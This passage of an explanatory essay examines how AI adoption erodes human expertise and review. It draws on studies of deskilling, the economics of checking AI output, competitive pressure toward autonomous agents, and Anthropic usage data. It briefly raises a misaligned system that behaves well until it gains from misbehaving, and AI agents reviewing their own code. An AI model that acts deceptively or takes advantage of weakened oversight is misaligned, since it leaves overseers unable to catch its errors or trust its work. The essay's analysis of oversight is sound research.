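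Firms could instead use AI to check AI, which costs very little. Catalini and colleagues warn that two systems with similar training are likely to miss the same mistakes, so more work would pass checks but less of it would be sound. Experiments by Shi and colleagues give this some support, since two AI models' mistakes overlapped more with each other than with people's. The experiments don't show how much worse the checking would be.

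### Costs that fall on other people

Unchecked work does harm when it looks right and isn't. Catalini and colleagues measure this as

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L

where L is the amount of work AI does, s is the share that people can check, and τ is how closely the AI's behaviour matches what people want. If an AI does 1,000 hours of work, people check a fifth of it and τ is 0.9, then X is 80 hours. That work uses up electricity, computers and money like the rest, and it counts as output until somebody discovers the fault.

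The firm that deploys an AI often doesn't bear the harm it causes. For example, a software company might sell a program that passes every test but has a hidden security flaw, and its customers' data might leak three years later. The paper calls this a "Trojan Horse" externality, a cost that falls on people outside the decision. Dropping human review already saves a firm money, and a firm that would not have to pay for the damage has little reason to pay for checking.

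This affects workers' bargaining power too. Restrepo concluded that a fully automated economy would lose little if people stopped working. Catalini and colleagues reply that it would lose its ability to tell good output from bad. They may be right, but workers can bargain only over what their employer would lose without them. If customers, rather than the employer, are harmed when output goes unchecked, society may badly need people to check it even though nobody will pay them to do so.

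In the bad outcome, the "Hollow Economy", measured output soars while less and less of it is useful to people. Catalini and colleagues think an "Augmented Economy" is also possible, in which firms deploy only as much AI as people can check and answer for. People would set the goals, examine the results and take responsibility, and AI would do most of the work in between. This would require tools that reveal mistakes sooner, simulated practice to replace lost junior work, and liability rules that make firms pay for failures so that they spend more on checking.

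The paper acknowledges that simulation has a limit. If a simulator could reproduce a job perfectly, an AI could learn the job from it. Simulated practice can bring people up to the current state of knowledge in a field but not beyond it.

### What Catalini and colleagues assume

Some of these results follow from the formulas. As computing power grows, AI can affordably do every task, but people's experience limits the share of tasks they can check. If people spend less time on routine work and don't replace it with practice, they lose experience, checking costs more, and they check less.

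But Catalini and colleagues assume that people spend less time on routine work as AI improves. If cheaper accounting led many more small businesses to hire accountants, juniors might have as much routine work as before, at least for a while. Catalini and colleagues also take the growth of computing power as given and hold wages and checking budgets fixed. They assume that AI drifts away from what people want whenever the gap is positive. They leave the Codifier's Curse out of the core model because including it would have made the mathematics much harder.

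An extension of the model reverses one of the main results. If experts' pay rises faster than their experience, checking costs more when the checker is more experienced, so a general loss of experience would make checking cheaper. Which result applies depends on how pay responds to experience, and the paper treats the reversed case as a feature of advanced work where mistakes take years to appear.

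The most important assumption here is that supervisors learn nothing from supervising AI, because time spent supervising does not appear in the equation for experience. Another is that an hour of routine work teaches the same amount whether or not an assistant does most of it. Researchers have begun to test both assumptions, and others have studied whether junior work is disappearing.

### Entry-level jobs

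Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and others which found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, while employment was stable or growing where they mostly used it to augment their work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) also cites research showing that junior hiring declined at firms that adopted AI.

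The fall in jobs for the youngest workers is what we would expect from the Missing Junior Loop, but the data alone don't show that AI caused it. The comparison is between young workers in occupations exposed to AI and other workers, so a slump that hit everyone equally can't explain the result. But those occupations may differ in other ways, such as how much they grew during the pandemic, and firms that adopted AI may already have been different from those that didn't.

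Neither finding shows what juniors learn, because a firm might hire half as many and train them well, or hire as many as before and have them spend their time approving AI drafts.

### Learning with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this on 52 programmers who already knew Python. Each had 35 minutes to complete two tasks using an unfamiliar software library, and half had an AI assistant that could write the complete, correct code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored about 17% lower and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the people working alone had run into more errors and had to fix them.

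Anthropic, where Tamkin works, said in its summary of the trial that people will need such skills to catch AI's mistakes. If so, the assistant weakened the ability its users would most need to supervise it.

Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four had it write everything, finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Another four kept asking it to find and fix their errors, took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven asked it only to explain concepts and fixed their own errors, and they averaged 22 minutes and 65%. Two had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the better scores may partly reflect more motivated or more able people. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure learning over months.

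Other experiments have found that people learn more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. They had spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching.

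Most of the students who used AI worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations. About 9% had it do the work for them. Their essays were better that day but no better a week later, when they had to write without AI. This group was probably fewer than ten students, and they had again chosen their own approach.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found that classes using AI tools their teachers had designed did better on exams where students could not use AI. The gain was 0.32 standard deviations (plausible range 0.06 to 0.59), enough to move an average student to about the 63rd percentile.

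The clearest evidence that an AI assistant's design matters comes from a trial that Fan describes, which Bastani and colleagues ran with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better than the control group on practice problems, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints and withheld solutions raised practice scores by 127% and did no detectable harm in the exam. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, existing differences between the students can't easily explain the result.

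Outside experiments, people are free to choose AI help that teaches them less. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which participants asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined an online mathematics platform and found that, after the release of ChatGPT, students remembered less on supervised tests of the kinds of problem that AI solves easily. On unsupervised tests, their odds of answering those problems correctly rose by 85% relative to other problems, so a teacher who saw only those scores would have thought students were learning more.

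*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), which followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025, makes a similar point about adults. Two programmers can produce the same work with AI even if one uses it to practise and the other uses it to avoid practising. The study found that signs of reliance on AI went with smaller gains in skill only among programmers who used it to avoid practising. Supervised contests that ban AI can reveal the difference, but an employer who sees only finished work cannot detect it.

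Working with AI can therefore teach people a good deal, contrary to the model's assumption, but only if they still do the thinking. An assistant that leaves the thinking to the user tends to be slower, so employers who want speed may not choose it. Fan cautions that the evidence can't yet show whether AI is eroding skills across populations. The experiments are small, and AI companies' huge records don't show what users can do on their own.

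Beginners may also learn less than experts from working with AI. Contractor and Reyes report on an experiment by Autor and others in which using an AI drafting assistant improved senior patent lawyers' later unaided work, but not junior lawyers'. The trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, describes two rounds of drafting and critique three months apart, with raters who did not know which drafts involved AI. The result suggests that people need some expertise before they can learn from correcting an AI. If so, firms can't simply have junior staff supervise AI drafting instead of writing drafts themselves.

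Experience did not always protect people. In an experiment with law students described in University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*, early help from AI led to better work later. But when all the students used AI to revise a memo, some of those with the strongest drafts made them worse.

### Doctors after AI

AI-assisted colonoscopy can show whether experts lose skills they already have. The doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, while an AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. The doctor still moves the camera and decides what to remove, so the AI assists the doctor instead of replacing them.

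*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The study did not assign patients at random, so the clinics might have seen different kinds of patients in the later months.

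A Norwegian trial published a year later found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres as a rough substitute for adenomas.

| Share of examinations that found a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
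|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better while using AI, and Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last. But after adjusting for differences between patients, they found that these doctors' results after using AI were about the same as before, so the doctors had neither learned nor forgotten much. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed at any stage.

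The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because a modest loss of skill would fit both. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the plausible change in the odds of finding a polyp ranges from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. For the Polish doctors, the plausible change in the odds of finding an adenoma is a fall of 11% to 47%. Three of the less experienced Norwegians did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which is too few to say much about them individually. Both studies lasted months or a few years, while the model concerns what happens when a generation of experts retires.

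### How much expertise an agent's user needs

The model also implies that experienced people get better results from AI because they can judge its work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people directed Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each transcript, rated how much the person seemed to know about the task, and judged whether the session had succeeded.

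Novices achieved verified success, meaning success with hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions. The rate for people rated intermediate or higher was 28% to 33% in sessions from the same month with the same kind of work and similar value. When a session ran into trouble, experts still achieved verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Novices gave up on 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

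Knowledge of the problem counted more than knowledge of programming. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert at that task, even without knowing Python. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs.

This is good news for people who know their field, but less so for top experts bargaining with employers. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, with little difference between intermediate and expert. An employer who can get nearly the same result from a competent person has little reason to pay for an outstanding one.

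The study gives weaker evidence about supervision, because a program with a hidden security flaw could pass its tests, satisfy its user and count as a verified success. Experts also delegated more, with a typical instruction leading to 12 actions by the agent and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. The people best able to check the agent's work therefore had more of it to check.

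The ratings may also overstate the value of expertise. One sign of expertise was that the person corrected the agent more than the agent corrected the person, but this pattern partly reflects how well the session was going. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone later used the code.

Most of the competent users in these sessions presumably learned their fields before coding agents existed. The accountant who spots the mistake at the end of the month has probably closed the books by hand many times. Anthropic's data can't show whether someone who uses an agent from the start of their career will ever become as good at spotting such mistakes.

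## Why competition favours autonomous agents, and what can resist it

An accountant who can spot an agent's mistakes still needs time to look for them, and a rival firm that skips this check can deliver accounts faster and charge less. If clients choose the rival, they lose the protection of the accountant's skill.

The idea of keeping AI as an assistant for safety goes back at least to the early 2010s, when Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, contrasted tools with agents. A tool such as Google Maps finds the best route and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to take it. An agent would find the best route and then drive. Karnofsky thought a very capable tool could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent. Gwern replied that competition would push people from tools to agents, because agents get more done and because acting makes them more intelligent.

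### The slow human step

Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that speeding up one part of a process can never save more time than that part took. Suppose a job takes 50 minutes of AI work and 10 minutes of human review. Dropping the review cuts the total time by only a sixth, but those 10 minutes become a larger share of the total as the AI gets faster.

| AI speed | AI work | Time with review | Time without review | Speed-up from dropping review |
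|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50 minutes | 60 minutes | 50 minutes | 1.2 times |
| 10 times faster | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 times |
| 100 times faster | 30 seconds | 10.5 minutes | 30 seconds | 21 times |

A firm that keeps the review can never finish the job more than six times faster than today, however good its AI becomes. Gwern's own example is high-frequency trading, in which programs compete to buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of the decision. Trading firms therefore keep people out of the process. When something goes wrong, people may struggle to find the fault before the losses mount.

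Most work is less urgent than trading, and a client who needs accounts once a year won't pay extra to get them ten minutes sooner. The firm can also start other jobs while one waits for review. But the number of reviewers limits how many jobs it can finish. If each review takes ten minutes, one person can review 48 jobs in an eight-hour day, whether the AI takes 50 minutes or 30 seconds over each. A firm that wants to deliver 480 must hire ten reviewers or review less.

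A firm can review less without giving up review entirely. If it checks one job in ten, review takes an average of one minute per job. With the fastest AI in the table, each job then takes 1.5 minutes on average, seven times faster than with full review. Dropping the remaining checks would make the work only another three times faster, so the pressure is strongest against checking everything. But the firm mostly learns from occasional checks how good the work is on average, and nobody has a chance to stop the other nine jobs before they go out.

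Programming shows this most clearly. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) explains that review used to keep pace with new code because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Agents now write a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph. Osmani's response is to have agents sort incoming changes before a person looks at them.

Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of those who answered, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Kerner also reports that 47% work in organisations that rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote, and that only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review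 sponsored the survey, so the results call for some caution. However, Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, interprets a much larger study, of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, as support for the view that people can't read code as fast as it is now written.

Some teams have stopped trying to understand all of the software they build. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude writes about 90% of the code for Anthropic's programming agent, and nobody on the team understands the whole program.

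### What a system learns by acting

Gwern's other argument would hold even if nobody were in a hurry. An agent can do whatever a tool does, because it can give advice and take no other action. So it should perform at least as well as a tool, provided it has learned when not to act.

Acting also gives a system better data to learn from. Recordings of thousands of random arm movements would teach a robot arm very little about gripping a cup, because almost none would end in a successful grip. An arm that tries its best guess, sees what happens and tries again will improve quickly. A system that can choose what to look at next can also learn from fewer examples, by asking about cases it finds uncertain. Records of human behaviour contain few very stupid mistakes, since people mostly avoid them, so a system that learns only from these records may behave strangely in unusual situations.

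Gwern's best example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games. It then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, partly because self-play exposed it to positions that had never come up in human games.

One reply to Gwern is that tools and agents will specialise. On this view, a model gets most of its intelligence by learning to predict a huge, fixed collection of text, and needs comparatively little further training to become useful as a chatbot or an agent. This fits GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, because predicting text took nearly all the computing power used to train it. It fits recent models less well, because developers also train them at length by having them attempt tasks and rewarding success. Eric Drexler, a researcher whose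 work Gwern lists among the opposing views, argued in 2019 that specialised tools would win economically despite the benefits of agency.

AlphaGo learned by acting, but a Go player could still use the finished program only for advice. Likewise, a hospital can use a model that learned by carrying out thousands of simulated tasks only to suggest doses. Gwern's argument about learning is therefore a good reason to expect the best assistants to come from models trained to act, but it doesn't show that the hospital will do better by letting the model give the drugs. That conclusion depends on Gwern's argument about speed and cost, which also has to account for the harm from mistakes.

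### When checking pays for itself

A firm that cares only about money should keep a human review if

error rate × detection rate × loss > cost of review

The error rate is the share of jobs the AI gets wrong, the detection rate is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and the loss is what an uncaught error costs.

Suppose a review costs 20, an uncaught error costs 10,000 and reviewers catch half of all errors. A review saves an average of 5,000 per AI mistake, so it pays for itself if the AI gets more than 0.4% of jobs wrong. If the firm bears only a quarter of the loss, and customers or strangers bear the rest, a review saves the firm only 1,250 per mistake, so the firm will drop the review once the error rate falls below 1.6%.

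When the AI gets between 0.4% and 1.6% of jobs wrong, the firm saves money by dropping a review that is worth having. The table shows the cost per job at a 1% error rate.

| Cost per job | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 20 | 0 |
| Loss from uncaught errors | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 70 | 100 |
| Part that the firm pays | 32.5 | 25 |

Dropping the review makes society worse off by 30 per job and the firm better off by 7.5. In a competitive market, the firm can use the saving to undercut rivals that still check, so a manager who would rather keep the reviewers may not be able to afford them. If the firm bore the whole loss, competition would favour firms that check, because skipping the review would raise a firm's costs. Competition therefore puts careful firms at a disadvantage mainly when other people pay for the mistakes.

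Even if firms were liable for all the damage they cause, they would have too little reason to guard against rare disasters. If one job in a million causes a billion in damage, a reviewer who catches half of these disasters prevents an average of 500 in damage per job and costs only 20. But a firm with assets of 10 million can't lose more than that, so the review is worth only 5 per job to the firm. A firm that does 1,000 jobs a year would also expect only one such disaster every thousand years, so if it judged by its own records, it would probably put the risk at zero. Together, ten thousand firms of that size would cause about ten disasters a year.

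Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of very bad outcomes, and worries about many systems failing at once could slow or stop the move to agents. Large firms have more reason than small ones to fear a disaster because they have more to lose.

### Better AI and weaker review

Suppose the AI's error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%. At 2%, even a firm that bears only a quarter of the loss keeps its reviewers, and the errors they miss cost society 100 per job. At 0.2%, even a firm that bears the whole loss would drop the review. Unchecked errors would then cost only 20 per job, so society is better off. Dropping a human check can therefore be the right decision, and anyone who argues for keeping people involved has to explain what those people would catch.

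But the saving may not last. If cheap AI leads firms to do a hundred times as many jobs, total damage becomes twenty times larger, even though each job is safer. Firms may also trust a better AI with bigger jobs. If an uncaught error costs 100,000 instead of 10,000, review is worthwhile at any error rate above 0.04%. And firms estimate the error rate from past mistakes, so it may be a poor guide to a misaligned system that behaves well until it has something to gain from behaving badly.

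The cost of human review can also rise as errors become rarer. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on how to pay people to stay alert when they almost never find an error. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on whether the finished work is accurate, the cost of getting people to make any effort grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection.

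In a simplified example, a firm pays its reviewer a bonus whenever a finished job is correct, and can't fine the reviewer when it is wrong. Careful checking catches half of all errors and takes effort that the reviewer values at 5. If the AI gets 10% of jobs wrong, careful checking raises the reviewer's chance of a bonus by five percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 100 to make the effort worthwhile. The minimum rises to 1,000 at an error rate of 1%, and to 10,000 at 0.1%. The firm would pay this bonus on almost every job, since almost every job is correct.

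Firms can get round this by planting mistakes, as airport security services do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans. If one job in twenty contains a planted mistake, and reviewers can't tell which but get 200 for each one they catch, careful checking earns them an average of 5 per job, however rarely the AI goes wrong. But planted mistakes train people to find the kinds of mistake the firm has already thought of.

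Bastani and Cachon find that a rational firm might delay adopting a better AI, accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Oversight is also easier when the AI is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know which work to check.

Reviewers may also catch fewer errors over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly let an agent continue stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. In the example, if the detection rate falls from 50% to 10%, a firm that bears the whole loss will drop the review once the error rate falls below 2% instead of 0.4%.

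Loss of skill can help agents spread. A firm that uses them may find that its reviewers get worse, correctly conclude that they no longer catch enough mistakes to justify their pay, and dismiss them. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that, because developers train models on human feedback, careless approvals could lead the next agents to do careless work. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and slowing the process at important moments. These measures would help reviewers catch more mistakes but make review slower or more expensive, and a firm that doesn't bear the losses from its mistakes has no more reason to adopt them than to pay for review at all.

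Expensive failures can make firms reconsider. After a series of outages at Amazon in early 2026, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that less senior engineers would now need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. It cited an internal email obtained by the Financial Times. In a statement to Fortune (2026), Amazon denied having such a rule and said that only one of the incidents involved AI and none involved AI-written code. Whatever happened, Amazon had an unusually strong reason to act because its own shop was offline. A firm has much less reason to act when its faulty software leaks other people's data three years later.

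### Rival firms

Firms might see the harm coming and still be unable to stop. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that replace workers who are also their customers. A firm that automates a job keeps all the wages it saves. But the dismissed worker then spends less at every firm, so that firm bears only a small part of the lost sales.

In their illustrative case, AI does a job for 30% of the wage, so automating it saves 0.7 of a wage. Workers spend half their income on what these firms sell, and new jobs or benefits replace 30% of the lost wages, so each dismissal reduces total sales by 0.35 of a wage. Each further job is harder to automate than the last. If N equal firms compete, and k measures how quickly the difficulty rises, each firm automates a share of its jobs equal to

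(0.7 − 0.35/N) / k

With k set to 1, a firm with no competitors automates 35% of jobs, because it bears the whole loss in sales. Two competing firms each automate 52.5%, ten each automate 66.5%, and the share approaches 70% as the number of firms grows. They would all earn more if they all stopped at 35%, but each does better by going further, whatever the others do. A voluntary agreement would therefore fail even if every firm understood the problem.

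More productive AI makes this worse in the model. Each firm automates more, hoping to take customers from its rivals, but when all of them do, none gains any. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that only a tax on automation, equal to the lost sales each firm ignores, corrects the incentive.

The numbers depend on workers spending half their income on these firms' products. That might be roughly true of the whole economy, but employees of a single industry spend only a tiny part of their pay on its products, so no industry would gain much by limiting its own automation. The basic version also assumes that the firms' owners spend nothing on these products. If owners spend some of their income on them, the excess automation shrinks but doesn't disappear. The model is therefore better evidence that rational firms can automate too much than it is of how much they will automate.

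Kulveit and colleagues add two reasons why firms that rely on people may fall behind. Training an expert takes years, while a firm can copy a good AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers also pay payroll taxes and must follow rules on minimum wages and safety, while few comparable costs apply to AI. A government could change this difference in costs without banning anything.

### Rival states

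Governments that want to protect human work or human review face competition too. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation to fall behind countries that give AI more power. Rulers may also want to replace officials because an AI system they control won't take bribes, build its own power base or refuse an order on principle.

Gwern describes how this pressure affected American drone warfare. The US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and Gwern saw signs that the workload was leading overseers to approve decisions without really reviewing them. By 2019, Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons whose actions people would audit only afterwards.

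Economic pressure works more slowly, but it accumulates. If two countries start with economies of equal size, and one restricts agents and grows by 3% a year while the other doesn't and grows by 6%, the second economy will be nearly 80% larger than the first after 20 years. The first will still have grown by 80%, and its citizens might be content with that unless the second country uses its wealth to threaten them. The danger for a cautious country therefore depends less on its growth rate than on how its neighbours behave.

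Kulveit and colleagues conclude that limits on AI will probably serve mostly as stopgaps unless countries coordinate. The more value a limit sacrifices, the more reason companies have to get round it. If only some countries adopt such limits, the most powerful economies may end up in the countries where people have the least influence. They cite Allan Dafoe, who argued in 2015 that economic and military competition constrains what societies can do in the long run, even if each society can make uncompetitive choices for a while.

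This is a good argument that a single country can't protect people everywhere by restricting agents, but a much weaker argument against restricting them at home, where the restrictions might last for decades.

### Whether the choice is real

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In *The future of AI is already written* (October 2025), they call the choice between agents that automate jobs and tools that help people a "false choice". They expect AI to assist people in the short run, because its abilities are still limited, and to replace them in the long run.

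The central example is cleaning rooms. A cleaner with a better vacuum or a robotic arm still has to be in the room. A robot that cleans on its own doesn't need the cleaner, so a manufacturer could build a thousand and clean a thousand rooms at once. This is a case of Amdahl's law in which the limit on output is people's presence instead of their review time.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that people have little control over which technologies appear. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently invented the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish, whose ancestors had been separated for more than 10,000 years, both developed irrigation, currency and bureaucracy. Barnett and colleagues think societies can do without a technology like nuclear power, which has good substitutes,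 but not one that gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage. They accept that governments can delay or regulate such technologies.

Luke Drago, co-author of *The Intelligence Curse*, replied in *Technocalvinism*, an essay that compares this view to the Calvinist belief in predestination. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport, even though hand-pushed carts would have saved a great deal of labour. Simultaneous invention shows that several people often think of the next step once it becomes possible, but not that a society will use what they invent.

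The wheel is a weaker example for today's companies because the Aztecs had no neighbours with carts, whereas an accountancy firm that refuses to use agents will soon compete with one that uses them.

Drago's better example is renewable energy. Solar power was far too expensive to compete with coal, so governments and investors paid for it until large-scale production made it cheap. This is differential technological development, which means deliberately speeding up safer technologies so that they arrive before more dangerous ones. Drago hopes that tools for workers could become cheaper and better in the same way.

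The comparison with solar power has a weakness that Barnett and colleagues had already identified. Solar panels were a good substitute for coal because the electricity from both is equally useful. A person with a tool is a good substitute for an agent only as long as the person adds something, and producing more tools doesn't make people faster. Subsidies could therefore improve the tools while the human part of the job remained the bottleneck. Drago admits that nobody can guarantee success.

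Drago also argues that only a few people can push AI forward, and that they could choose to build something else. Meta reportedly offered one researcher a billion dollars, and the researcher refused until Meta added another half a billion. This shows that such researchers can bargain for enormous pay, but it is weaker evidence that they would change AI's direction, since this one took the job. Their influence may also fade quickly if AI takes over more of the research.

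One part of the reply is that workers who fear an agent will take their job will pay for tools that keep them competitive, and there are many more workers than companies. Drago thinks firms selling to workers could therefore improve their products faster than firms selling automation to big companies, which buy slowly. Drago's company, Workshop Labs, is trying to build AI models that learn from one person's knowledge and serve only that person. If this works, employers could not simply copy what the worker knows.

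But this market depends on workers having money. Drago warns that once enough people have lost their jobs, they won't be able to pay for the tools, so developers must build them now. A worker's tool also has to keep widening the gap between what the worker produces with AI and what the employer's AI produces alone. Otherwise, the worker is paying for a tool to keep a job that the employer could cut anyway.

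### What delay is worth

*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize, largely agrees that technology shapes societies. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that always reaches the valley floor. The reply points out that some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years, and that the Amish still live much as they choose despite modern competition. Britain was bound to lose its empire, but how it did so mattered a great deal. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while hundreds of thousands of people died when India became independent.

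Critics of the Mechanize essay also object that it assumes people will always be as bad at coordinating as they are now. Barnett and colleagues cite nuclear weapons as a technology that nobody could stop, but the world has far fewer warheads than at the height of the Cold War, and no country has used one in war since 1945. Kulveit and colleagues want investment in forecasting and in tools that help people cooperate and bargain collectively. Such tools would weaken the competition that makes agents hard to refuse, although nobody knows whether they would work between hostile governments.

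*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), an economics paper, also concludes that where these systems take society "is a design choice", since people can build institutions that shape which agents companies make and how those agents deal with people. That is true of many details. Autonomy also comes in degrees, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes five by the user's role. An insurer might let an agent pay small claims, require approval for large ones and forbid it to change its own instructions. Competition pushes the insurer to allow more autonomy, but more strongly for some of these decisions than for others.

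The arguments that competition favours agents are strongest about the long run. Once an AI makes few enough mistakes, a person who reviews everything slows the work down and prevents little harm, so firms that compete on price or speed will drop the review. Gwern and Barnett et al. give reasons to expect this change, but none of these arguments shows when it will happen. The timing depends on error rates, who pays for mistakes and how well people check the AI's work.

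Barnett and colleagues would rather shorten that wait, because they expect automation to bring medical cures and great wealth. This is a serious reason, since people would die because of a delay if they are right. But the case for speeding up automation has to depend on those benefits, because the claim that automation is inevitable doesn't justify it. Even if automation is coming anyway, people still have to decide whether they would be better prepared for it in five years or in fifteen.

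## What usage data show about the move from assistance to delegation

Competition may push firms from assistants to agents, but we need data to know how fast they are moving. AI companies have some of this data because they know what their customers ask for. Since early 2025 Anthropic has published its data in a series of reports called the Anthropic Economic Index.

### How Anthropic sorts conversations

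For each edition, Anthropic takes a sample of conversations (a million in recent editions) and has its own model, Claude, sort them into five types. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) counts three types as augmentation: asking for an explanation, working on something with Claude over several rounds, and asking for feedback on one's own work. The other two count as automation: the user either hands over a task with hardly any back-and-forth, or hands it over and then passes back comments, for example by asking for an email and then for a more casual version.

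The types describe how people talk to Claude, which is only loosely related to what they add to the result. If a translator asks for a draft of a chapter in one message and spends a week rewriting it, the conversation would count as automation. A conversation in which someone asks Claude to explain a tax rule would count as augmentation, even if they copy the explanation into a letter to a client.

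In November 2025, 46% of the conversations on Claude's chat site were for work, 35% were personal and 19% were for coursework. The share of conversations classed as augmentation can therefore rise because more students want something explained, even if people use AI at work the same way as before.

### Small swings in chat

| Conversations from | Augmentation | Automation | Tasks handed over with little back-and-forth |
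|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Automation exceeded augmentation only once, in the August data that Anthropic (2025) published that September. Anthropic later concluded that the August figure exaggerated the speed of the trend, but that the trend was real because automation was still four percentage points higher in November than in January. It also suggested that new features, such as memory that lasts between conversations, might have encouraged people to collaborate more. Anthropic (2026) reported in its March edition that augmentation had risen slightly again by February.

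These changes are too small to be strong evidence. Anthropic classified the November conversations with a newer model than it used for the August ones. It says that switching models usually has a modest effect, but a modest effect could explain a change of four or five points. The reported starting figure for augmentation also changed, from 57% in the first edition to 56% in later ones. Each sample also covered only one week. Between November and February, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because of school holidays, and personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up.

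A more serious problem is that programmers have been leaving chat. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of programming and mathematical tasks fell by 18% in chat and rose by 14% in traffic through Claude's programming interface, which includes Claude Code. Suppose that 52 of every 100 chat conversations are augmentation, and that 20 of the 100 are about programming, including 12 of the augmentation conversations. If the programmers move to an agent and hand over all 20 jobs, 40 of the 80 remaining chats are augmentation. The published share, which covers only chat, falls from 52% to 50%, while the share across both products falls to 40%.

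Anthropic seems to have noticed this problem. Its June 2026 edition, still the latest in mid-November, said that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. Anthropic began sampling continuously instead of for one week per edition, and it grouped chat with Cowork, its agent for office work. The new figures are therefore not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

### The same task in a chat and with an agent

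For the June edition, Anthropic had a model rate, from 1 to 5, how much Claude decided for itself in each session. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, the rating was higher in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork. The average difference was 0.37 points. About two-thirds of it arose because people delegated more of the work on the same kind of task, and the rest came from differences in what they were making. The typical conversation that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, while the typical Claude Code session that produces one contains a single instruction from a person.

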